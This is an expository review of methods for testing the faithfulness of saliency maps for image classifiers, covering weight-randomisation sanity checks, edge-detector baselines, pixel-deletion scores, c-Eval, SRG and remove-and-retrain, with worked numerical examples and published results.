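In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and recomputed the saliency map. Then they did the same to the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

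In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the network until it predicted more than 95% of these shuffled labels correctly. It can only do this by memorising, and on new digits it does no better than guessing, about 10% accuracy on MNIST. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

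They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the scores. For ImageNet photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of the two maps in small windows, and a measure of how well edge directions match. They left these two out for MNIST because they suit natural images better. The MNIST correlations appear only in charts, without printed values, but the pattern is clear.

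| Method | How it scores a pixel | With random weights | With shuffled labels (a digit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Derivative of the class score | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Derivative times pixel value, or a sum of derivatives along a path | Input still visible, signs change | Digit still visible, signs change |
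| Guided backpropagation | Derivative, with negative values dropped on the way back | No change | Changes somewhat, but most of the digit stays positive |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient map and Grad-CAM pass, but that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, fail. They warn that an analyst could mistake an Integrated Gradients map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) contains a similar MNIST example, in which a 3 is still visible in the gradient × input map of a network fitted to randomised data.

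### Why the digit shows through

In the middle case, the map keeps the digit's shape but the signs of its scores change. The shape remains because gradient × input, like Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, gives every black pixel a score of 0 regardless of what the network has learned.

Multiplying a digit with 150 white pixels and 634 black ones by two unrelated sets of random numbers, in place of two gradients, gives two maps. If tied pixels share an average rank, the expected rank correlation between the maps is 0.985 when signs are ignored and 0 when they are kept. The first figure is so high because every white pixel ranks above every black one in both maps. The order among the white pixels is random, but it has little effect on the correlation.

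So the unsigned correlation is nearly useless for these methods on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised an early objection on this basis, having found that their method passes the weight test when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues also report this difference between signed and unsigned correlations. On ImageNet, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The signs in an Integrated Gradients map therefore do depend on the weights, but many papers print only the magnitudes, as a grey picture, and the objection does little to defend those pictures.

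### The edge detector

A classical edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially for guided backpropagation. They also warn of confirmation bias, because an object's edges often coincide with what a person expects the classifier to use.

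Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a tiny convolutional network. It slides one filter over the image, replaces negative results with 0 (an operation known as ReLU) and adds up the results. A pixel's derivative then depends only on which of the filter positions around it are active, meaning they gave a non-negative result. Inside a uniform area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge, different positions are active, so the derivative changes.

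This one-dimensional example shows the same thing for six pixels in the middle of a longer row. The filter has arbitrary weights of −2 for the left neighbour, 1 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for the right neighbour. As in Adebayo and colleagues' derivation, a result of 0 counts as active.

| | Black | Black | Black | White | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
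| Filter result | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Derivative | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The largest derivative is at the first white pixel, exactly on the edge, even though this filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for deeper networks but don't prove it.

On MNIST, even an edge detector would score very well on sharpness and plausibility, because the edges of a handwritten digit are its outline, which is also what a person would draw when asked which pixels matter. A deletion test can also compare an edge detector with saliency maps, since the test needs only a ranking of the pixels.

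### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation passes derivatives back from the class score to the pixels, as in computing a gradient map. Both methods block the derivative at every ReLU that was inactive for the image. Guided backpropagation also sets to 0 every negative derivative that arrives at a ReLU, which makes the maps much cleaner.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why. Suppose a network's input is a patch of two pixels, white (1) on the left and black (0) on the right, and its filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with its output added to the class score and once with its output subtracted.

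On this patch, the first two filters give 1 and the last two give −1, so the ReLU shuts the last two off. The ordinary gradient adds up the surviving filters, each multiplied by its weight on the class score:

(1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The result is bright on the left and dark on the right, like the patch. The ReLU keeps only the filters that resemble the patch, so their sum resembles it too, unless negative terms cancel it. In a real random network, the terms in the gradient cancel imperfectly, leaving noise.

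Nie and colleagues prove a general version for a random network with one convolutional layer. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image and the gradient map approaches random noise, regardless of the class. The network needs fewer filters when each one covers a smaller patch. A random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected one with 70,000 hidden units, even though Nie and colleagues had shrunk the image for the fully connected network.

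After training, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, because the first-layer filters respond mainly to edges and patches without edges drop out. But it still recovers nearly the same part for every class. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

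Their experiments also qualify Adebayo and colleagues' finding of "no change". With a randomly initialised VGG-16, a standard network for photographs, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a cat picture, but with the trained network, much of the background was gone. The convolutional weights clearly affect the map, while the weights of the final layers, which turn features into a class, barely matter. On MNIST the background is already black, so the trained filters have much less to remove, which may be why random and trained networks give such similar maps there.

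### Is MNIST too easy to fail on?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a sound method appear faulty. An MNIST image contains only one object, the digit, which determines the label. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps would then agree even if the saliency method were perfect.

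They describe this as confounding, because the task influences both the network that results from training and the images the tester feeds in. To isolate the network's effect on the map, they recommend comparing trained and random networks over several tasks, including artificial ones for which the two should respond to different features of the images.

For one such task, they deleted the bottom half of randomly chosen MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. For another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because its maps for these two networks differed from each other and from the random network's map. Each trained network's map marked the object relevant to its task.

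Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye. This is a weak basis for overturning a result about the dangers of that method. Still, the tasks have known right answers, and they are unlikely to have imagined the difference between a map that marks a rectangle and one that marks a digit.

Their result also fits Nie and colleagues' theory better than it first seems. A network that only has to find rectangles can learn filters that discard much of the digit, and guided backpropagation then shows which parts of the image the convolutional layers keep. It doesn't show why the network chose one class over another, which is what most people want from a saliency map.

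Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. They worry that this requirement, applied carefully, is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

### Noise passes, and some similarity is correct

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient map, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, even though it does worse than all three in the weight test.

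This doesn't settle which test is right. Blurring mostly removes edges and texture, which guided backpropagation marks, so the blurred replacement may have favored that method. Binder and colleagues say that their deletion test is imperfect, but they also found two faults in the weight test that would help explain the gap.

First, noise scores well on the test. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about 0 for unrelated noise maps, so they count as completely different. The same holds for other similarity measures. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated theirs by comparing gradient maps with random numbers, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. A program that ignored the image and the classifier and printed new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from the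 noise.

The test's second fault is that a good map should not change completely. The test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers stay the same for most of it. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever the upper layers are. A faithful map should therefore give it a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units in the last intact layer is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the layer above is randomised, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the class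 scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two variants of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), intended to fix its problems. Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised at once. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should be more disorderly than one of a trained network. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), the workshop version, reports that both variants make the test more reliable.

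Measuring complexity doesn't reward a method for producing unrelated noise, since a map that is already noise can't become much more disorderly. But it could create a new problem on MNIST. If the measure is the entropy of the pixels' shares, a gradient × input map of a digit with 150 white pixels can't exceed log₂ 150, or 7.2 bits, because the black pixels always have a share of 0. A gradient map can reach log₂ 784, or 9.6 bits. The maximum possible rise in entropy would therefore differ between the two methods for a reason unrelated to how well they explain the trained network.

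### What a pass proves

If a method always gives the same map for the same image and network, passing the test proves that the map depends on the weights, but not that it shows which pixels matter. Suppose a method seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and uses the output as a saliency map. It passes because the trained network always gets the same map and any change in the weights produces a completely different one, yet its maps contain no information about which pixels matter.

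A low correlation with a random network's map can't support a claim about faithfulness, but people still use the test to make one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier called HiT and applies the weight test to its saliency maps. The maps changed a good deal, and the paper takes this to suggest that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees".

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its learned masks pass the randomisation test, becoming less similar to the originals as more layers of the classifier are randomised. The usual test would be meaningless for NICE, because its trained mask network takes in only the image, so randomising the classifier would leave every mask unchanged. A fair test would train a new mask network for the randomised classifier and compare the two sets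 of masks.

### The same map for two classes

The weight test compares two networks on one class. A user who wants to know why a network chose "frog" over "bird" needs maps that differ between two classes on one network. *CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) tests for this by computing two maps for each image, one for the most probable class and one for the runner-up, and measuring the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%.

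That is a lenient threshold, since two random selections of 5% would overlap by only 5%. The five existing methods still failed in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network, across four ImageNet networks. Grad-CAM, which had passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, failed on three of the four networks. All five methods are either Grad-CAM or closely related to it, so the result doesn't extend to gradient maps or learned masks.

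Williamson and colleagues write that many methods produce "nearly identical" maps for different classes. Their figures include examples, but their statistical test supports a milder claim, because a method fails if they couldn't show that its median overlap is below half. Some overlap is also legitimate. The two most probable classes for one of their images are "valley" and "cliff", and the same rocks may well be evidence for both.

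The results also depend on which layer the map comes from. When Williamson and colleagues tested DenseNet, all five methods passed with maps from the last convolutional layer, but four failed with maps from a later normalisation layer. Their closest dataset to CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. They retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 five times, and every method passed each time.

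Their own method, also called CASE, subtracts the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. It passed the class test on all four ImageNet networks. But when they removed the top pixels and measured the loss of confidence, CASE did not do significantly better than Grad-CAM. On one network, VGG, LayerCAM failed the class test but caused a larger drop in confidence than CASE (0.154 compared with 0.132). Williamson and colleagues sensibly suggest that evidence shared by two classes can strongly affect the network's confidence in either.

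### A map without a classifier as a control

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) turned the idea behind the edge detector into a measured baseline. The study tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in mammograms of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. It covered three saliency methods and 1,345 views of malignant lesions. The main score is the ratio of saliency per pixel on the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast, expressed in bits, so each additional bit doubles the ratio.

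All three methods scored lower in dense breasts, but lesions there are also harder to see, which alone could make a map worse. Jaheen therefore computed a map without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one. This map shows small bright areas that stand out from their surroundings.

| | Score in dense breasts minus score in other breasts |
|---|---|
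| Conspicuous spots, no classifier | −0.44 bits |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits |
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits |
| Occlusion (blurring one window at a time) | −1.27 bits |

The control map, made without a classifier, had about half the gap of Grad-CAM and most of the gap of Integrated Gradients. After correction for multiple comparisons, only occlusion had a significantly larger gap than the control.

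Jaheen used networks with random weights as a second control, for Grad-CAM and in part for Integrated Gradients. The maps from these untrained networks showed no gap between dense and other breasts, and this time the difference from the trained networks was significant. So the gap seems to need learned weights, though a simple filter can produce part of it. Jaheen tested faithfulness separately, by removing pixels.

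The same control would take almost no effort on MNIST. A paper that reports a Gini index or a deletion score for its saliency maps could report the same metric for an edge detector and for a map that marks every non-black pixel.

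## Scoring maps by deleting pixels from CIFAR-10 images

An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so a good test of faithfulness should score its maps poorly. Tomsett and colleagues checked whether deletion tests do this on CIFAR-10. They scored an edge detector and four saliency methods, using two replacement values for the deleted pixels and both deletion orders. The edge detector ranked low under one deletion order and among the best under the other.

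### Four methods and an edge detector

The classifier was a network with six convolutional layers and an accuracy of 86% on the test images. Tomsett and colleagues compared five kinds of map. Two were the gradient map and gradient × input, and the other three were:

| Map | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition | The pixel's share of the class score, which the method passes back layer by layer |
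| SHAP | Estimate of the pixel's average effect on the output when added to different selections of the other pixels |
| Sobel edge detection | Steepness of the change in brightness around the pixel |

Unlike the gradient map and deep Taylor decomposition, gradient × input and SHAP can give a pixel a negative score, which means that the pixel counts against the predicted class.

For the deletion test, Tomsett and colleagues removed 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of the 10,000 test images, one at a time. They replaced each pixel with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour. They also deleted pixels in 100 random orders and subtracted the average result from each method's AOPC, so a score of zero means the map did no better than chance.

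Their other score, F, is the correlation test mentioned earlier, in which every change starts again from the original image:

F = average over all images of the correlation between sᵢ and [ f(original image) − f(image with only pixel i changed) ]

Here sᵢ is the saliency of pixel i. To save computation, Tomsett and colleagues used the same 100 randomly chosen pixel positions in every image.

The average F was close to zero for every method, and lowest for the edge detector. This may be because of the network's high confidence rather than poor maps. Its confidence was above 0.99 on 59% of the test images, and changing a single pixel probably moves such an output very little, which leaves little variation for the saliency scores to correlate with. F also misses pixels that matter only together. For the classifier that recognises a 7 by either of its strokes, changing any one pixel would have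 almost no effect.

### Different replacement values, different winners

Under MoRF, gradient × input ranked first when deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but SHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. The gradient map and deep Taylor decomposition tied when the mean colour was used, but the gradient map did better with random colours. So someone promoting any of these methods could improve its result just by choosing the replacement value.

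*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) shows that this problem exists even for linear classifiers. The earlier example, with a class score of 2x₁ − 5x₂, a white pixel 1 and a black pixel 2, shows why.

| | Score at the start | After changing only pixel 1 | After changing only pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pixel with black | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Add random noise between 0 and 1 (average result) | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |

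Replacing a pixel with black lowers the score only for pixel 1, which agrees with gradient × input (2 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2). Adding noise lowers the score only for pixel 2, which agrees with the gradient map (2 for pixel 1 and 5 for pixel 2).

Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier, gradient × input gives the best possible deletion score when deleted pixels are set to zero. When noise is added instead, they say the best ranking is the plain gradient, from the most positive weight down. That order seems backwards, because their noise only brightens pixels, so the classifier's score falls fastest when the most negative weight comes first, as in the table. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights with noise but also on the pixel values with zeros.

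This may explain why gradient × input won on CIFAR-10. Tomsett and colleagues standardised the network's inputs, so replacing pixels with the mean colour set them to zero, which favours gradient × input. It doesn't explain why SHAP won with random colours. If random colours average out near the mean colour, a linear classifier would give nearly the same ranking for both replacements, so the change in winner is presumably due to the network being nonlinear.

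No replacement for deleted pixels is obviously neutral. Picard and colleagues tested eleven on ImageNet photographs and found that those that removed more of the evidence also produced images less like the classifier's training images. With most replacements, the classifier still confidently predicted some class after every pixel had been replaced. The team proposes computing a separate "blank" image for each classifier, chosen to bring its last hidden layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off, but the search for the blank may not find the best one.

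### Why LeRF rewards edges

LeRF ranked the methods consistently for both replacement values, but its ranking was the opposite of MoRF's. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition were best, SHAP was third and gradient × input was last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, such as the sky behind an aeroplane. LeRF deletes those areas first, and setting them to the mean colour removes little information that distinguishes the classes. The output therefore stays high, and the map gets a good LeRF score.

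Under MoRF, the same maps are at a disadvantage, because painting the pixels along an edge with the mean colour weakens the edge without removing it. If four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, replacing the middle two with a mean of 0.5 turns one step of 0.7 into two steps of 0.3 and 0.4, which the classifier can still detect. Both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better under MoRF with random colours, which break up the edge more thoroughly.

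The other reason is negative scores. LeRF deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first, which for SHAP and gradient × input are the ones that supposedly count most against the predicted class. Deleting these should raise the output, but an output of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than random deletion, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8.

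The Sobel detector has no access to the network, yet it produces sharp, edge-like maps with excellent LeRF scores. Neither property is therefore evidence that a map explains the classifier.

### Agreement between images

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between judges:

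α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha measures how well the methods' rankings agree across images. It is 1 if all images give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

| | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colour, without |
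|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 100 deletions | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 100 deletions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| F | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha was 0.48, partly because MoRF consistently ranks the edge detector low. With only the four real saliency methods, alpha never exceeds 0.37. The method with the best average over 10,000 images can easily be the wrong choice for the next image. The averages look very precise because averaging over so many images makes their confidence intervals tiny, even though individual scores vary widely.

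Some of this variation may come from the images rather than the maps. Across the test images, MoRF and LeRF scores were positively correlated for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. If these are correlations of the raw scores, as they appear to be, the sign is surprising. A high AOPC is good under MoRF but bad under LeRF, so two measures of the same quality should be negatively correlated. A positive correlation would make sense if the network's predictions are more fragile on some images, where the output falls whichever pixels are deleted first. Frogs fit this pattern, as their maps had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than those of other classes.

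These results come from one network and one task. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. They advise developers to use several scores and check how each could be misleading, and they give the edge detector's success under LeRF as an example.

### Changing everything except the marked pixels

*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) keeps the marked pixels fixed and searches for the smallest change to the other pixels that makes the classifier predict a different class, so it doesn't require choosing a replacement value. The size of this change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is the map's c-Eval. A high value means that keeping the marked pixels fixed makes the prediction hard to change, so the test is closer to sufficiency than to necessity.

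Marking more pixels can only raise the score, so Vu and colleagues compare maps of equal size, usually the top 10% of the pixels. They also divide the score by the smallest change that flips the prediction when no pixels are fixed, because predictions are easier to flip for some images than for others.

Suppose a linear classifier scores the predicted class 10 points above the runner-up, and this lead depends on two pixels with weights 3 and 4. If both pixels can take any value, the smallest change that closes the gap is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2. Fixing the pixel with weight 4 raises this to 10/3, or about 3.3, while fixing the other raises it only to 10/4, or 2.5, so the pixel with weight 4 is the better explanation.

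c-Eval needs no replacement value, but in a linear classifier it still favours a gradient map of the lead, because this calculation doesn't use the pixels' current values. Deletion with zeros similarly favours gradient × input.

On MNIST, c-Eval has a clear advantage over a deletion test that paints pixels black, because its search can brighten an unmarked background pixel. Vu and colleagues tested eight methods on 1,000 digits. SHAP scored exceptionally well, although they thought its maps looked worse at first glance than those of several other methods. In one image of a 4, only SHAP marked the black gap at the top. Vu and colleagues point out that this gap is essential to the prediction, since filling it with white should change the result. SHAP's map therefore appears to be more faithful for this image, even though it looks less convincing.

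The MNIST rankings also largely agreed with those from an earlier score that erases pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that either score measures faithfulness, because the earlier score is also a deletion test.

A bigger worry is that Vu and colleagues search for changes using methods designed to fool classifiers, which often succeed with faint patterns that no camera or pen would produce. C-Eval may therefore measure how well a set of pixels protects the network against such attacks, more than how the network classifies ordinary images. Finding the smallest change is also difficult, and a search that stops too early makes a map look better than it is. For their larger experiments, Vu and colleagues used faster attacks that find bigger changes, after a test on 30 explanations showed that the results correlated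 well with those of a slower attack.

The differences between maps can also be very small. On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, the explanation from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, had a c-Eval of 0.630. A square of the same size in the middle of the picture had 0.615. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that c-Eval works, since LIME should beat a square, but a 2% lead on one photograph is weak evidence.

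Their CIFAR-10 experiment covers four methods and 500 images. They put it in an appendix because they knew of no earlier ranking on this dataset to compare it with. They observe that most maps containing an object's characteristic parts have a relatively high c-Eval, but this checks a faithfulness score against what people find plausible. Grad-CAM was at a particular disadvantage because the network's last convolutional layer was so coarse that the method could select from only four regions of each image.

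### Combining the two deletion orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the deletion test but use both orders at once. Their symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, is

SRG = average output during LeRF deletion − average output during MoRF deletion

In the earlier example, the outputs under MoRF were 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.475. If the outputs under LeRF are 0.9, 0.9, 0.89 and 0.88, their average is about 0.89 and the SRG is about 0.42. A random map has an expected SRG of zero.

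The reason to combine the MoRF and LeRF orders is that the sum of their gains has the same range for every replacement value. Suppose a harsh replacement leaves an average output of only 0.2 when pixels are deleted in random order. Under MoRF, even a perfect map can lower this by no more than 0.2, so good and bad maps get similar scores. Under LeRF, a perfect map can raise it by up to 0.8. If a gentle replacement leaves 0.8 instead, MoRF has the larger range, but the two ranges still add up to 1.

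Blücher and colleagues tried this with 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five replacement methods, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000) and two networks. MoRF produced 17 different rankings of the saliency methods and LeRF produced 23, but SRG produced only 7, which differed mainly among the lower-ranked methods. The patch count affected the MoRF and LeRF rankings about as much as the replacement method did.

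In their final comparison, gradient maps had an SRG of 0.25 and gradient × input only 0.05, barely above random. Ignoring the signs raised gradient × input to 0.19, so negative scores seem to cause trouble here too.

When Picard and colleagues calculated SRG for 12 methods with 10 replacement values, the rankings were as unstable as before. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues had not tried replacements that remove enough information. The two results are compatible, because even when the range is constant, a replacement can suit one method's maps better than another's and so change the ranking.

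Neither group reports testing SRG on an edge detector, so it is also unclear how SRG would score one. When deleted CIFAR-10 pixels are replaced with the mean colour, edge-like maps seem to get too much credit under LeRF and too little under MoRF. These two errors might partly cancel out, but they could also leave the edge detector with a respectable score. The experiment would be easy to run with Tomsett and colleagues' set-up.

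Combined scores are common in current work. *Learn to Rank* (2026) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) both measure faithfulness as insertion minus deletion. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most salient pixels first, so with the same replacement it is LeRF in reverse. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* notes that such scores can be sensitive to their settings.

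### The same problem in breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested these settings on a classifier that labels breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. Attention masking can make it ignore a patch completely. A convolutional network like Tomsett and colleagues' can't do this, because every pixel must have some value.

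The table gives the average output during MoRF deletion for some of the methods, so lower is better. The "black" and "white" values lie far outside the range of normal scans.

| | Black | White | Lowest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
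| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method is barely distinguishable from random deletion with black patches, probably because a black patch disrupts the network wherever it is, but the same method is far ahead of random with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the top two methods change places, but this is weaker evidence because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap whichever replacement is used. The same applies to their comparison of the full deletion curve with its first 30%, where Gradient Attention Rollout moves slightly ahead of Grad-CAM.

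Whether a map is specific to one class made a larger difference. Some methods explain a particular class, while others show only which patches the network attends to in general. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's to 0.409, so much of the two methods' lead had come from explaining a specific class.

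Poolpol and colleagues say the result can also be affected by the size of the patches and by whether the tester records the network's confidence in the class it predicted or in the true class, though they didn't test either choice. The two classes differ whenever the network is wrong, as it was on 43% of their test scans and would be on 14% of Tomsett and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images. Tomsett and colleagues used the predicted class, which makes sense if the aim is to explain what the network did.

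With so many choices, a researcher could also pick the settings that make a favoured method win. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows this on several datasets, using changes to the settings that seem harmless. It proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one, which takes fairly little compute on CIFAR-10 because the images are small.

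## Removing pixels and retraining, and masks whose shape reveals the class

A deletion test gives the classifier damaged images unlike any in its training data. If its output falls, the deleted pixels may have mattered, or the damage may have disrupted the classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new classifier, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

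### Remove and retrain

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It scores a saliency method in four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
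4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy indicates a better method. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two controls that don't use the classifier: randomly chosen pixels and the Sobel edge detector. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
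|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Sobel edges | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random, except that guided backpropagation was slightly ahead at 10% removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels, but they left the reason to future research.

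The result for the gradient is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because these rankings kept the signs of the scores and so ranked strongly negative pixels last. The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues drops the signs. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which has the same effect on the ranking, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

### What the new classifier can do without

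ROAR measures the accuracy of a new classifier, so it shows how much evidence for the class is left in the images. It does not directly measure which pixels the original classifier relied on.

Suppose a classifier recognises a handwritten 7 only by its top bar, although the diagonal would do just as well. A faithful map marks the bar. ROAR deletes the bar from every 7 in the training set, the new classifier learns to use the diagonal, and accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant evidence and suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since it should drop sharply once all the redundant pixels are gone.

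The opposite error is also possible. To show that retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the class. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as a success for ROAR.

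But the original model may well have relied on those 12 features, because all 16 share a random disturbance. A smaller example shows why this matters. Suppose z is positive for one class and negative for the other, n is random noise, and the image has three pixels:

pixel 1 = z + n, pixel 2 = n, pixel 3 = 2z + n

A classifier that computes pixel 3 − pixel 2 gets 2z and is always right. It needs pixel 2, even though pixel 2 carries no information about the class by itself. A new classifier trained without pixel 2 can compute pixel 3 − pixel 1, which is z, and is also always right. ROAR would therefore rate pixel 2 as unimportant, which is true of the data but not of the original classifier. The best linear model for the 16 features generally works in the same way, estimating the disturbance from all of them and subtracting it.

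### Reading the outline of the hole

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object. ROAR then paints over the object with a fixed colour, but the new classifier can still give the right answer from which side the painted patch is on.

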